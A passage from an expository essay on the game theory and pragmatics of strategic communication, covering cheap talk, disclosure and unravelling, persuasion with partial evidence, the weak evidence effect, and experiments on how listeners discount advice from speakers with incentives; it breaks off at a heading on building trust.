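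Farrell and Rabin call a speaker's claim about what she intends to do self-committing if she would have a reason to carry it out once the listener believed it. They use an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If they choose differently, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0. When Artemis says "I'll hunt stag" and Calliope believes her, Artemis does best by keeping her word, so the claim is self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because Artemis would want Calliope to believe it even if she secretly planned to hunt rabbits. Calliope's belief would then raise Artemis's payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that talk would achieve nothing here, while Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would do a lot to bring about the stag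 hunt.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

In most selling, the buyer's and seller's interests overlap only partly. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what cheap talk can achieve in such cases.

Suppose the customer wants a laptop and has explained what it is for. The seller can now tell how powerful a machine the customer needs, a number $t$ that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The customer doesn't know $t$, listens to the seller and buys a machine of power $a$. The customer wants $a$ to equal $t$, and the seller wants it to be higher than $t$ by a fixed amount $b$, which both of them know:

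$$U_{\text{customer}}=-(a-t)^2,\qquad U_{\text{seller}}=-(a-t-b)^2.$$

The bias $b$ depends on both the seller's commission and the seller's concern for the customer. If the seller earns a commission $c$ per unit of power and gives the customer's payoff a weight $w$, the seller's favourite machine has power $t+c(1-w)/(2w)$. A commission of 0.2 and a weight of 1/2 give a bias of 0.1.

With that bias, the seller can't convey $t$ exactly. If the customer believed every figure, the seller would overstate $t$ by 0.1. If the customer subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the seller would add 0.2, and so on. Vaguer statements can still be informative. Suppose the seller says "a basic model will do" when $t$ is below some cut-off $x$, and "you need a powerful one" when it is above. A customer who understands this buys a machine in the middle of the relevant range, so the two statements lead to purchases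 of $x/2$ and $(1+x)/2$.

For this to be an equilibrium, a seller who sees a $t$ of exactly $x$ must be indifferent between the two statements, or sellers on one side of the cut-off would switch. That seller's favourite machine, $x+b$, must therefore lie midway between the two purchases:

$$x+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2}+\frac{1+x}{2}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{2}-2b.$$

When $b$ is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the customer buys 0.15 or 0.65. A seller at 0.3 would like to sell 0.4, which is 0.25 from both. A seller at 0.25 would like to sell 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and so recommends the basic model. This seller would like to exaggerate a little, but the only other recommendation would lead the customer to buy far more than the seller wants.

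The same condition applies at every boundary, so each range must be wider than the one below it by $4b$. The widths of three ranges can sum to 1 only if $b$ is below 1/12, so a seller with a bias of 0.1 can make at most two distinguishable statements. As $b$ rises to 1/4, the cut-off between the two ranges falls to zero and the lower range disappears. When $b$ is 1/4 or more, the customer buys 0.5 whatever the seller says.

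| Bias $b$ | Most informative division of $t$ | Customer buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 0.15 or 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1 | 0.05 or 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | no division | 0.5 |

The statement that goes against the seller's interest is more precise. With a bias of 0.1, "a basic model will do" narrows $t$ to a range 0.3 wide, while "you need a powerful one" leaves a range 0.7 wide.

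The customer's suspicion also costs the seller money. The seller's average loss is about 0.093 with no communication and about 0.041 with two statements. It would be only 0.01 if the seller were bound to tell the exact truth, so on average this seller would prefer to be unable to lie, but cheap talk provides no way to make that commitment.

Crawford and Sobel showed that under fairly general assumptions every equilibrium divides the possible states into ranges in this way. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof. Farrell's credibility test is poorly suited to this game. With a bias of 0.1, if the customer believed a new claim that $t$ is above about 0.63, exactly those sellers who see such a $t$ would gain, so the two-statement equilibrium fails the test. Blume and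 colleagues point out that the test rejects every equilibrium of such games whenever informative talk is possible.

### What people reveal in experiments

When interests coincide, people can learn to communicate even with symbols that initially have no meaning. In a 1998 experiment that Blume and colleagues review, six senders could use only the letters A and B to communicate with six receivers, with random re-pairing over twenty rounds. Everyone could see which letters senders had used in earlier rounds. Communication succeeded 48 per cent of the time in the first round, no better than chance, and 95 per cent of the time in the last.

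People convey less the further their interests diverge, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) describes this as one of two regularities from 25 years of experiments. The other is that there is little or no support for the model's main prediction, about which messages and actions people will choose. In particular, people convey more than the model predicts.

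In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006), senders' messages revealed more about the true state than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on those messages more than that equilibrium predicts. Average payoffs were still very close to the predicted ones.

Senders may overcommunicate, revealing more than equilibrium predicts, partly because working out the best lie is hard. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) had the same Taiwanese participants play a game with five possible states and a simplified version with three. The sender, who had an incentive to exaggerate, advised a receiver who wanted to match the true state. Participants overcommunicated in both versions but came closer to equilibrium in the simpler one. This fits the idea that many people reason only a step or two beyond the literal meaning.

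Another possible reason is that people dislike lying, and even a mild dislike can make a large difference. Suppose that exaggerating by an amount $d$ causes the laptop seller $kd^2$ of discomfort, and ignore the upper limit on $t$. In one equilibrium, the seller always exaggerates by $b/k$ and the customer subtracts exactly that much. With $b$ at 0.1 and $k$ at 1/2, every claim is 0.2 too high, and a customer who knows this recovers the exact truth. The seller doesn't exaggerate further because the extra discomfort would outweigh the gain. Blume and colleagues describe a general model of this kind, in which inflated language misleads only naive listeners.

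Outside the laboratory, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than other items but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use a round price to signal that they will take less in order to sell faster. A patient seller does not want low offers, so buyers have reason to believe the signal even though anyone can type a round number.

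### When silence is bad news

Sometimes the customer can check what the seller says, as when the seller has a certified test report that nobody can forge and decides only whether to show it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of speakers who can withhold information but can't lie to separate work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. In the standard case, speakers end up revealing everything, even when they have strong reasons to conceal it.

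Suppose the report gives a score from 1 to 5, with all scores equally likely, and the price rises with the score the customer expects. If no seller ever showed a report, the customer would expect 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 can do better by showing theirs. The remaining sellers have an average score of 2, so those with a 3 show their reports as well. That lowers the average among silent sellers to 1.5, which makes it worth showing a 2. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only sellers with a 1 with nothing to gain from showing their reports, so the customer can infer a score of 1 from silence.

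The argument depends on several premises, and if any of them fails, a seller can hide a low score. The customer must know that the seller has a report. If half of all sellers have none, a silent seller may have nothing to show, and the expected score of a silent seller settles at about 2.6. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 then keep quiet and pass for sellers without a report. The burden of showing the report must also be small. If it is equivalent to losing 0.6 points, a seller with a 2 will stay silent, because distinguishing himself from a seller with a 1 gains him only half a point.

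For talk to be informative, speakers who know different things must also want the listener to tell them apart. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco can hire her for either task or as a better-paid manager who chooses between them. If she tells Rayco which task it is, she loses the manager's salary. She prefers to say nothing whichever task it is, so Rayco can't infer the task from her silence.

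The unravelling argument also assumes that the listener's response varies by degrees. Franke and colleagues consider a listener who can only accept or reject the speaker, when most speakers are of high quality. The listener may then accept everyone who makes a vague claim, so a high-quality speaker gains nothing by being more specific. They restore the unravelling by adding a small chance that the listener is tired or distracted and responds to a vague claim by picking at random one of the possibilities it allows. High-quality speakers then have a reason to rule out the worse possibility, so anyone who stays vague reveals that they are of low quality.

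Finally, the listener has to draw the inference. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game where a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either shows it or sends a blank. Senders earn more when receivers guess high, and receivers earn more when they guess accurately. Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Receivers who saw a blank guessed too high unless they had repeated feedback on their results. Senders predicted these guesses well on average, so many of them were right to expect to earn more by withholding a low number.

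### Choosing which facts to show

A seller rarely has time to show everything, so some silence is unavoidable. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, who also have a chapter in Benz's collection, ask what should persuade a listener when a speaker can present only part of the evidence. The speaker always wants the listener to say yes, but the listener wants to do so only when it is justified. In their approach, the listener chooses a rule for which statements to accept, knowing that the speaker will choose statements to suit the rule.

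One of their examples has five facts, each equally likely to favour the speaker or not. The listener should agree if at least three favour the speaker, but the speaker can show only two. In the shop, the facts might be whether a laptop does well on battery, screen, speed, keyboard and weight. If any two good results persuade the customer, the seller also succeeds with every laptop that has exactly two good results, and these make up 10 of the 32 possible combinations.

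The customer can do better by putting battery, screen and speed in one group and keyboard and weight in another, and buying only if the seller shows two good results from the same group. A laptop with three good results must have at least two in one group, so the customer never turns down a good machine. Of the ten combinations with exactly two good results, only four still lead to a purchase.

Under this rule, the customer should say no to a seller who shows a good battery and a good keyboard, even though both facts are true and favourable. A seller with a better pair to show would have shown it. For the same reason, weak evidence for a claim can count against it. The rule works only if the seller knows how the customer groups the facts, since otherwise a seller with a good laptop might show the wrong pair.

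### Speaker relevance

A customer who reads a sales pitch this way asks what the seller would have found worth saying. Franke and colleagues call this speaker relevance, meaning that information is relevant to speakers if conveying it serves their own goals. Grice's maxim of Relation concerns what serves the shared purpose of the conversation, so the two kinds of relevance coincide in cooperative talk. Franke and colleagues think they usually coincide in other talk too, because listeners can choose whom to listen to and useful speakers gain status. But when a speaker stands to gain more from concealment, the listener should reason from the speaker's goals.

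In one of their examples, a man is applying for a job in Portugal, where he would live with his wife and two children. The interviewer asks, "Do you speak Portuguese?" and he answers, "My wife does." The interviewer will conclude that he doesn't, because his own Portuguese would help his case most and he would have mentioned it. The answer doesn't settle whether the children speak Portuguese, because he has little to gain from saying whether they do. A theory based only on how informative each answer is would not explain this difference.

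The applicant doesn't want the interviewer to draw this conclusion, so it counts as an implicature only if an implicature can be something the speaker doesn't intend to convey. Franke and colleagues leave that question open, since the listener reasons in much the same way as when inferring "not all" from "some". The difference is that a cooperative speaker would have made the stronger statement to help the listener, while the applicant would have made it to help himself.

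Speaker relevance also helps to explain evasive answers. When A asks where C lives and B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France," Grice's explanation is that B doesn't know the town. If both know that B does know, A will conclude that B is unwilling to say. Franke and colleagues model this with two possible towns, Cannes and Nice. Naming the right town is worth 1 to A, and correctly recognising that B wants to keep it secret is worth 0.7. After a vague answer, guessing between the towns is worth only 0.5 on average, so A does better to stop asking.

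B can keep the secret better if A thinks that B may not know the town. A can then mistake the same vague answer for ignorance, so B hides both the town and the wish to hide it without saying anything false. As with the missing test report, the concealment works because some honest speakers would have said the same thing.

Franke and colleagues use iterated best response to model how a listener might see through such an answer. Each player responds to an opponent who reasons one step less, and the simplest players take words literally or pick any true statement at random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, models that start from literal meaning can handle conflicting interests because players can move away from that meaning as they reason. Models that allow only true statements rule out lying from the start.

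In the case of Alex and the cookies, a listener who takes "some" to mean "not all" is one step ahead of the literal listener. If Alex says "some" after emptying the plate, he is one step ahead of that listener, and a listener who expects him to do this is one step ahead of Alex. That listener has recognised Alex's aim but still doesn't know whether any cookies are left.

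## Inferring the speaker's motive from what was said

A listener who knows that Alex wants to hide an empty plate can take that into account when interpreting what Alex says. More often the listener doesn't know what the speaker wants and, like the customer in the shop, has to infer both the speaker's motive and the facts from the same words.

### One recommendation, two unknowns

Suppose that products A and B are equally likely to be the better one for the customer. Half of all sellers are helpful and recommend the better product. The other half are selfish and always recommend A, which pays them a commission. That gives four equally likely cases:

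| | A is better | B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful seller | "Buy A" | "Buy B" |
| Selfish seller | "Buy A" | "Buy A" |

Hearing "buy A" rules out the case in which the seller is helpful and B is better, and leaves the other three cases equally likely. A is better in two of those three cases, and the seller is selfish in two of them, so the customer should raise the probability of each from 1/2 to 2/3.

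The two questions were independent before the seller spoke, but not after. If a friend who used to work in the shop tells the customer that this seller is helpful, A is certainly the better product. If the friend says the seller is selfish, the probability that A is better falls back to 1/2, because a selfish seller would have recommended A whether or not it was better.

The customer can also infer the seller's motive from how good the product turns out to be. If A is the worse product, only a selfish seller could have recommended it. If A is the better one, both kinds of seller would have recommended it, so the odds that the seller is selfish return to even. This removes the suspicion that the recommendation raised, but it gives the customer no reason to trust the seller more than an average one.

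Even after many purchases, good advice is no evidence of goodwill if the seller's interests and the customer's coincided each time. If the customer comes back with three unrelated needs and the seller recommends A every time, the seller is selfish with probability 8/9, since a helpful seller would do this only one time in eight. But if A turns out to have been the better product all three times, the odds are even again.

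A customer can infer the seller's motive only when a helpful seller and a selfish one would say different things, which in this example is when B is better. A customer who already knows that B is better for some purpose could therefore test the seller by asking what to buy for that purpose. Only a helpful seller would answer "buy B", at least if selfish sellers don't suspect a test.

The example assumes that helpful sellers never make mistakes. If they pick the wrong product one time in ten, the probability that a seller who wrongly recommends A is selfish falls from 1 to 10/11. The customer then has to judge competence as well as motive. Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against accidental or deliberate misinformation. Vigilance in this sense means adjusting how much one believes a speaker based on the speaker's competence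 and motives.

### A speaker who wants to persuade

Real sellers are rarely as crude as the selfish one above. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, extended the Rational Speech Act model to speakers who care about the truth but also want the listener to reach a particular conclusion. Their speaker's utility has two terms:

$$U(u;s,s^*)=\log L_0(s\mid u)+\beta\,\log L_0(s^*\mid u),\qquad S_1(u\mid s,s^*)\propto\exp\big(\alpha\,U(u;s,s^*)\big).$$

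Here $s$ is the true state and $s^*$ is the state that the speaker wants the listener to believe is the true one. As before, $L_0$ is the literal listener and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. The bias parameter $\beta$ sets how strong the persuasive goal is. When $\beta$ is 0, the model is the standard one of a helpful speaker. At the opposite extreme, the first term disappears. Alex is an example, since he cared only about what the household believed about leftovers.

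The first term keeps a biased speaker truthful however large $\beta$ is, for the same reason as in the standard model. The extended model therefore describes people who choose among true statements to support their case, and it would have to be changed to describe liars.

To see what $\beta$ does, imagine a seller with time to mention one of three true facts about a laptop. Each is equally informative about the machine as a whole, so the first term doesn't favour any of them. On hearing them, a literal listener would become 60, 80 or 90 per cent confident that the laptop is a good one. When $\alpha$ is 1, the seller chooses each fact in proportion to that confidence raised to the power $\beta$:

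| Bias $\beta$ | Mentions the 60% fact | Mentions the 80% fact | Mentions the 90% fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 26% | 35% | 39% |
| 10 | 1% | 23% | 75% |

The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. A customer who believes that $\beta$ is 10 and hears only the 60 per cent fact will strongly suspect that the seller had nothing better to mention. If the customer doesn't know $\beta$, the same rule can estimate it together with the facts, as Barnett and colleagues explain:

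$$L_1(s,\beta\mid u)\propto S_1(u\mid s,\beta)\times P(s)\times P(\beta).$$

The table of helpful and selfish sellers is a small example of such a joint calculation, with two types of seller instead of a continuous range of biases.

### When weak evidence backfires

Because a biased speaker picks the strongest available argument, a weak argument can make the listener less inclined to accept the conclusion. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. The usual example is a prosecutor whose single unimpressive witness leaves a juror more inclined to acquit.

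A hypothetical example shows how this can be rational. A juror starts with even odds on guilt. Strong evidence, such as a clear recording, is available in 80 per cent of cases where the defendant is guilty and 10 per cent where the defendant is innocent. A weak witness is available in 60 per cent of guilty cases and 40 per cent of innocent ones, whether or not there is strong evidence. The prosecutor shows only the strongest item available.

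If the juror had come across the witness by chance, the probability of guilt would rise from 50 to 60 per cent. But when the prosecutor calls the witness, the juror also learns that there is no strong evidence. In a guilty case, the chance of having the witness and nothing stronger is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. In an innocent case it is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, three times as high, so the probability of guilt falls to 25 per cent.

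| What the prosecutor shows | Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | Resulting probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 0.80 | 0.10 | 89% |
| The weak witness | 0.12 | 0.36 | 25% |
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.54 | 13% |

The prosecutor is still right to call the witness. The juror ends up less convinced than before the trial, but would be even less convinced if the prosecutor presented nothing, for the same reason that buyers think less of a product when its seller says nothing about a test report. The lack of strong evidence hurts the prosecution, and the witness partly makes up for it.

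The effect depends on what the juror thinks the prosecutor would have done with stronger evidence. If prosecutors who have both items show the strong one less than about 45 per cent of the time, the witness raises the probability of guilt after all. The effect also requires the prosecutor to know what evidence exists. Barnett and colleagues mention a related model of faint praise by Harris, Corner and Hahn, in which "James has very good handwriting" counts against James only if the speaker would know of any better qualities, which someone who has seen only a letter from him would not.

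Other explanations of the weak evidence effect don't involve the speaker. A weak argument might prompt people to think of alternatives, or people might discount any evidence that falls short of some standard, whoever presents it. The effect alone therefore doesn't show that people are reasoning about motives. Barnett and colleagues tested a prediction unique to the social explanation, that weak evidence should backfire only for people who expect the speaker to show the strongest evidence.

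### The Stick Contest

The Stick Contest experiment stands in for a courtroom. It uses five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that are hidden from a judge. Two contestants can see all five, and each may show the judge one. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the average length is above five inches, and the other earns it if the judge decides it is below. The judge knows these rules and rewards. Contestants can't lie, since they can only show real sticks, and everyone can see how strong a piece of evidence is.

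A six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer" is weak evidence. If all whole-inch lengths are equally likely, drawing a six-inch stick at random from the five raises the chance that they average more than five inches to 54 per cent, from 47. But if the six-inch stick is the longest of the five, that chance is only about 3 per cent.

Of 804 recruits, 723 completed the task and passed the attention checks. They first took the role of the contestants and said which sticks each contestant would show from a set measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. Then they acted as judges, moving a slider between 0 and 100, with 50 as the neutral point, after seeing one stick.

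In the first phase, 485 participants (67 per cent) expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a weak stick, their average rating was 34.7, well below neutral and against the contestant who had shown it. The other participants rated such sticks 50.1 on average, which is roughly neutral. One judge explained that "the blue would have shown a longer one if it was there". In an earlier sample of 708 people, those who expected the strongest evidence gave a similar average rating of 37.5.

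The average of 34.7 is far above the 3 per cent expected if contestants always showed their best stick, so people seem to treat contestants as biased, but not completely. Barnett and colleagues' best-fitting model puts $\beta$ at about 2.3. It also lowers every rating by about 11 points, in case people use the slider in a skewed way, so some of the drop below 50 may be unrelated to the contestants' motives. The 15-point gap between the two groups is better evidence, because skewed slider use would presumably affect both.

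The formal comparison of models is less decisive. Barnett and colleagues scored each model on a criterion that rewards close fit and penalises flexibility; lower scores are better. The pragmatic model scored −16.4 when it included what each participant had expected in the first phase. Without those expectations it scored −13.3, the same as a model in which judges count any evidence below a minimum strength as negative. Each score has a standard error of more than 9, although the error on the difference between two scores may be smaller. The pragmatic model's advantage thus comes from including participants' expectations, which the rival model left out. In principle, the rival model's minimum could also vary with what the judge expects of the speaker, and Barnett and colleagues accept that their idea could fit into such a model.

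The experiment also measured people's expectations without manipulating them. People who expected weaker evidence might have been paying less attention, which would affect both phases. But they did almost as well on stricter checks, and some gave good reasons for their choice, such as wanting to look less obvious. Everyone played contestant before playing judge, which may have made them more aware of the contestants' motives than, for example, a juror who has never had to argue a case.

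### How speakers slant the truth

The juror's reasoning is only as good as its assumption about how prosecutors choose what to show. Experiments with speakers suggest that this assumption is roughly right, but that people slant their words less neatly than the models predict.

Macuch Silva, Lorson and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic use of English quantifiers in the reporting of quantitative information*, asked English speakers to describe exam results in a way that made the results sound either good or bad. According to Linglib's *Strategic Use of English Quantifiers*, an online formalisation of the study, 60 people in the first experiment each saw 20 tables of results for five students and twelve questions. They filled the first two gaps in "In this exam … of the students got … of the questions …" with "all", "most", "some" or "none", and the last with "right" or "wrong".

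A reporter in such a task can slant the results a great deal without saying anything false. If every student got eleven of the twelve questions right, a friendly reporter could describe the results as "just short of 100% success", and a hostile one could say that "no students got all the answers correct". Both phrasings come from *Strategic use of quantifiers in reporting statistics*, by Macuch Silva, Lorson and Winter.

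In the second experiment, people who had to make very bad results sound good tended to choose weaker words than other obvious candidates, as a suspicious listener should expect. If someone trying to praise a class says only that "some of the students got some of the questions right", the listener can guess that "most" would have been false. However, participants also leaned towards positive descriptions when asked to make the results sound bad. A listener who expects critics to use the harshest true description would therefore take mild criticism as better news than it is.

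In *Modeling manipulative language use*, Macuch Silva, Cummins and Franke fitted a version of the Rational Speech Act model to people's descriptions in another production experiment. A single weight in the speaker's utility sets the balance between informing and arguing, from purely informative to purely argumentative. Allowing for argumentative aims helped, but some people's choices were more manipulative than any such balance could explain, so a listener who relied on the model would trust those people too much.

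Part of the difficulty is in measuring how strongly a statement supports a conclusion. Linglib's *Argumentative Strength for Quantity Expressions* gives a measure that goes back to Merin (1999), in which the strength of an utterance $u$ for a conclusion $G$ is

$$\log_2\frac{P(u\mid G)}{P(u\mid \text{not }G)}.$$

In the prosecutor's case, the strong evidence scores $\log_2(0.8/0.1)=3$, and the weak witness scores about 0.6 if the juror considers only how often such witnesses exist. If the juror considers how often a prosecutor would rely on such a witness, the score is $\log_2(0.12/0.36)\approx-1.6$. So the same testimony can count for or against guilt, depending on whether the juror takes into account that the prosecutor chose to use it.

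In the follow-up study *What guides utterance choice in argumentative language use?*, participants had an explicit goal to argue for. The paper compares several measures of argumentative strength and finds that the most popular one does not account for some of the participants' choices, although the models as a group did much better than a baseline. Cummins and Franke (2021) describe the strategic speaker as both a problem and an opportunity for a rational hearer, because the usual inferences no longer hold, but a hearer who knows how such speakers choose their words can learn from the slant itself.

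### Weighing incentives against goodwill

Barnett and colleagues' speaker wants the listener to believe something. A seller usually cares more about what the customer does, and may also care to some extent whether the customer is happy with it afterwards. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, model this speaker with a weighted sum of both parties' rewards from an action $a$:

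$$R_{\text{joint}}(a)=w\,R_L(a)+(1-w)\,R_S(a).$$

$R_L$ is the listener's reward, $R_S$ is the speaker's own, and $w$ is the same weight as in the seller's payoff earlier, running from 0 for a wholly selfish speaker to 1 for a wholly altruistic one. The speaker works out how likely a naive listener is to take each action after each possible utterance, and favours utterances that lead to a high joint reward:

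$$S(u\mid R_S,R_L,w)\propto\exp\Big(\alpha\sum_a R_{\text{joint}}(a)\,\pi_{L_0}(a\mid u)\Big).$$

The term $\pi_{L_0}(a\mid u)$ is the probability that the naive listener does $a$ after hearing $u$. The vigilant listener then works backwards from the utterance to the rewards, averaging over whatever is uncertain about the speaker:

$$L_1(R_L\mid u)\propto\sum_{R_S,\,w} S(u\mid R_S,R_L,w)\,P(R_S)\,P(R_L)\,P(w).$$

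When the speaker's reward is unrelated to the listener's, a large incentive "explains away" the recommendation. Oktar and colleagues compare this to seeing water on a window. Rain would explain it, but if you notice that the sprinkler is on, rain becomes less likely, even if the sprinkler comes on at random. Similarly, a speaker could recommend a product because it is good for the listener or because the speaker gains from it. If the speaker's gain is enough to explain the recommendation, the listener has less reason to infer that the product is good.

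How quickly this happens depends on $w$. In a simplified version of the model, an acquaintance chooses to recommend the first of two credit cards and expects you to follow the advice. Beforehand, the two cards were equally likely to be the better one for you. The table shows how likely the first card is to be the better one after the recommendation, when $\alpha$ is 4 and a bonus of 1 is worth as much to the acquaintance as getting the better card is to you.

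| Speaker's bonus for the first card | Stranger ($w=0.2$) | Partner ($w=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 97% |
| 1 | 52% | 96% |
| 3 | 50% | 92% |

A bonus of 1 makes the stranger's advice almost uninformative, since the stranger would probably have recommended the card anyway. It barely weakens the partner's advice, because a partner would rarely send you to the worse card for that amount. As long as the two rewards are independent, even the largest bonus doesn't bring the probability below 50 per cent, so knowing about the bonus can make advice useless but never gives you a reason to do the opposite.

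The result is different if the speaker and listener gain together. Suppose the card company splits the referral bonus equally between the two of them. A larger bonus still gives the speaker a stronger reason to recommend the card, but it also makes the card better for the listener. The extended model in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* represents this with a correlation parameter $\rho$. For positive $\rho$, and a speaker's reward $x$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability that the product is good for the listener is

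$$P(R_L=1\mid R_S=x)=(1-\rho)\times\tfrac{1}{2}+\rho\,x.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8 and the speaker stands to gain the maximum, this probability is already 90 per cent before the speaker says anything. The recommendation may add little, but the listener no longer has a reason to distrust it.

### Experiments on credit cards, houses and medicines

Oktar and colleagues first tested the model's predictions on 77 people. Participants imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card, and they rated how good the card was. They rated it again after learning that the recommender would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Ratings fell as the bonus rose, but less for recommenders whom participants considered more altruistic.

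With a stranger, however, ratings dropped below the neutral point. Participants apparently thought the card might be worse than other cards, whereas in the model a stranger's bonus can at most make the advice worthless. They may have taken a large bonus as a sign that the bank makes its money back from customers. If it does, the two rewards would be negatively correlated, and the listener would be right to take the bonus as a warning.

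A larger experiment, with 626 people, repeated the design and added scenarios about houses and medical prescriptions. Each scenario combined four informants with four levels of incentive. Participants rated how much they agreed that the recommended option was better than the alternatives. They later rated how much each informant cared about them and how attractive each incentive was, and the model took these later ratings as inputs. Its average predictions for the 16 combinations correlated with participants' average agreement ratings at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for medicines.

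These figures are less impressive than they look, because they compare averages. The correlation within individual participants was 0.60 on average. The model also had three parameters that the experimenters fitted to the answers. A much simpler rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from the speaker's benevolence, has no fitted parameters and scored better on the Akaike information criterion, a measure that balances fit against complexity. The model and the rule each accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation in the answers. However, the Bayesian model better predicted how much a given rise in the bonus would lower trust in different informants. The two should differ here because the simple rule predicts the same drop for a stranger as for a partner.

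The second experiment, with 555 people, was a sharper test because it linked the speaker's reward to the listener's. The referral bonus was now shared. In the housing scenario, estate agents earned high commissions on good houses that had to sell urgently and were steeply discounted. Drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. If people simply distrust anyone with an incentive, higher incentives should still have lowered their ratings.

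Instead, ratings rose with the incentive. The model's predictions correlated with average answers at 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the subtraction rule's predictions correlated negatively, at −0.59 for credit cards, −0.21 for houses and −0.49 for medicines. A rule that adds the incentive instead of subtracting it would have worked here but failed in the first experiment. People might switch between the two rules depending on the situation, but they would then need a way to tell which situation they were in.

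The experimenters explained to participants that the rewards went together, asked a question to check, told them whether they had answered correctly and then explained again. They also excluded 83 people who still hadn't understood. The incentives in these scenarios also make the offers better regardless of who gives the advice. A card with a large shared bonus is worth more to anyone who signs up, and a discounted house is a better deal even if nobody recommends it. The results are good evidence that people don't discount incentives mechanically, but weaker evidence that they work through the speaker's reasoning as the model does.

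### When nobody states the incentive

In all of these experiments on listeners, participants knew the incentives because the experimenters had told them. The judge in the Stick Contest knew which contestant wanted which verdict, and the credit-card participants knew the exact size of the bonus. They had to judge how much a stranger or friend cared about them, but they did so from the relationship and not from anything the person said. People can evidently allow for a motive once they know about it. The customer who has never heard of the commission has the harder task of inferring it from the sales talk. (Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) have since asked whether language models are similarly vigilant.)

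In principle, a listener can recover the facts from a speaker whose motives are uncertain. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) modelled listeners who hear a series of selectively true reports. In one example from the paper, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Credulous listeners, who assume that the speaker wants to inform them, learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to mislead. Vigilant listeners came closer to the truth, even when the speaker only wanted to persuade, because they considered what else the speaker could have said. They took longer because a listener who allows for several possible motives learns less from each report.

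Real people may find this inference harder. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had learners guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues given by informants with different intentions, and found limitations in how the learners reasoned about random and deliberately misleading clues. In a work in progress, *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, Madhyastha (2026) simulated readers who track a speaker's intentions to different depths, and concluded that partial awareness of those intentions seems worse than none. This is a prediction about readers, since the simulation used fact-checkers' verdicts on published claims rather than measurements of what readers believe.

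These models all require the listener to put probabilities on motives, which a historian reading a dead king's inscriptions can hardly do. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) formalises a rougher method. The biblical historian Baruch Halpern named the principle after an Assyrian king whose annals reported the burning of a grain field as the conquest of a territory. Halpern's rule is to ask what the least is that the king could have done to make such a claim. "I conquered Egypt" might mean that he raided a border post in the Sinai.

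The method assumes that the king couldn't invent a campaign, because his first audience knew too much. Conradie and colleagues represent this with a relation between states, building on Glazer and Rubinstein's work on persuasion. An arrow runs from state $s$ to state $s'$ if a speaker who knows that $s$ is true might claim $s'$. On hearing $s'$, the listener concludes that the truth is one of the states with an arrow leading to it. If a king would claim to have conquered Egypt after conquering it, sacking a town or raiding a border post, but not after staying at home, then a reader who finds this claim in the annals can conclude that there was at least a raid.

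This method gives the reader a set of possibilities without showing which is most likely, but it works even if the narrator's goals are partly unknown. The reader still needs some idea of which way the narrator would stretch the truth. A king who boasts to his subjects may plead weakness when he asks an ally for troops, and it would then be a mistake to look for the least he could have done. Conradie and colleagues also point out that a clever speaker can give the listener a false idea of how he distorts the truth, like a conjurer who lets the audience think they have spotted the trick.

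## When the speaker expects to be read

Suppose a selfish seller suspects that the customer already knows B is the better product and is only testing him. He will say "buy B", giving up one commission to keep the customer's trust for later. This is mimicry, in which a speaker with a hidden aim says what an honest speaker would say because the listener is looking for a difference between the two kinds of speaker.

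Speakers can fake any cue to motive once they know that listeners use it. The cue can still be useful, depending on how much a speaker with a hidden aim must give up to fake it and how much they stand to gain later from the listener's trust.

### Building trust in order to spend it

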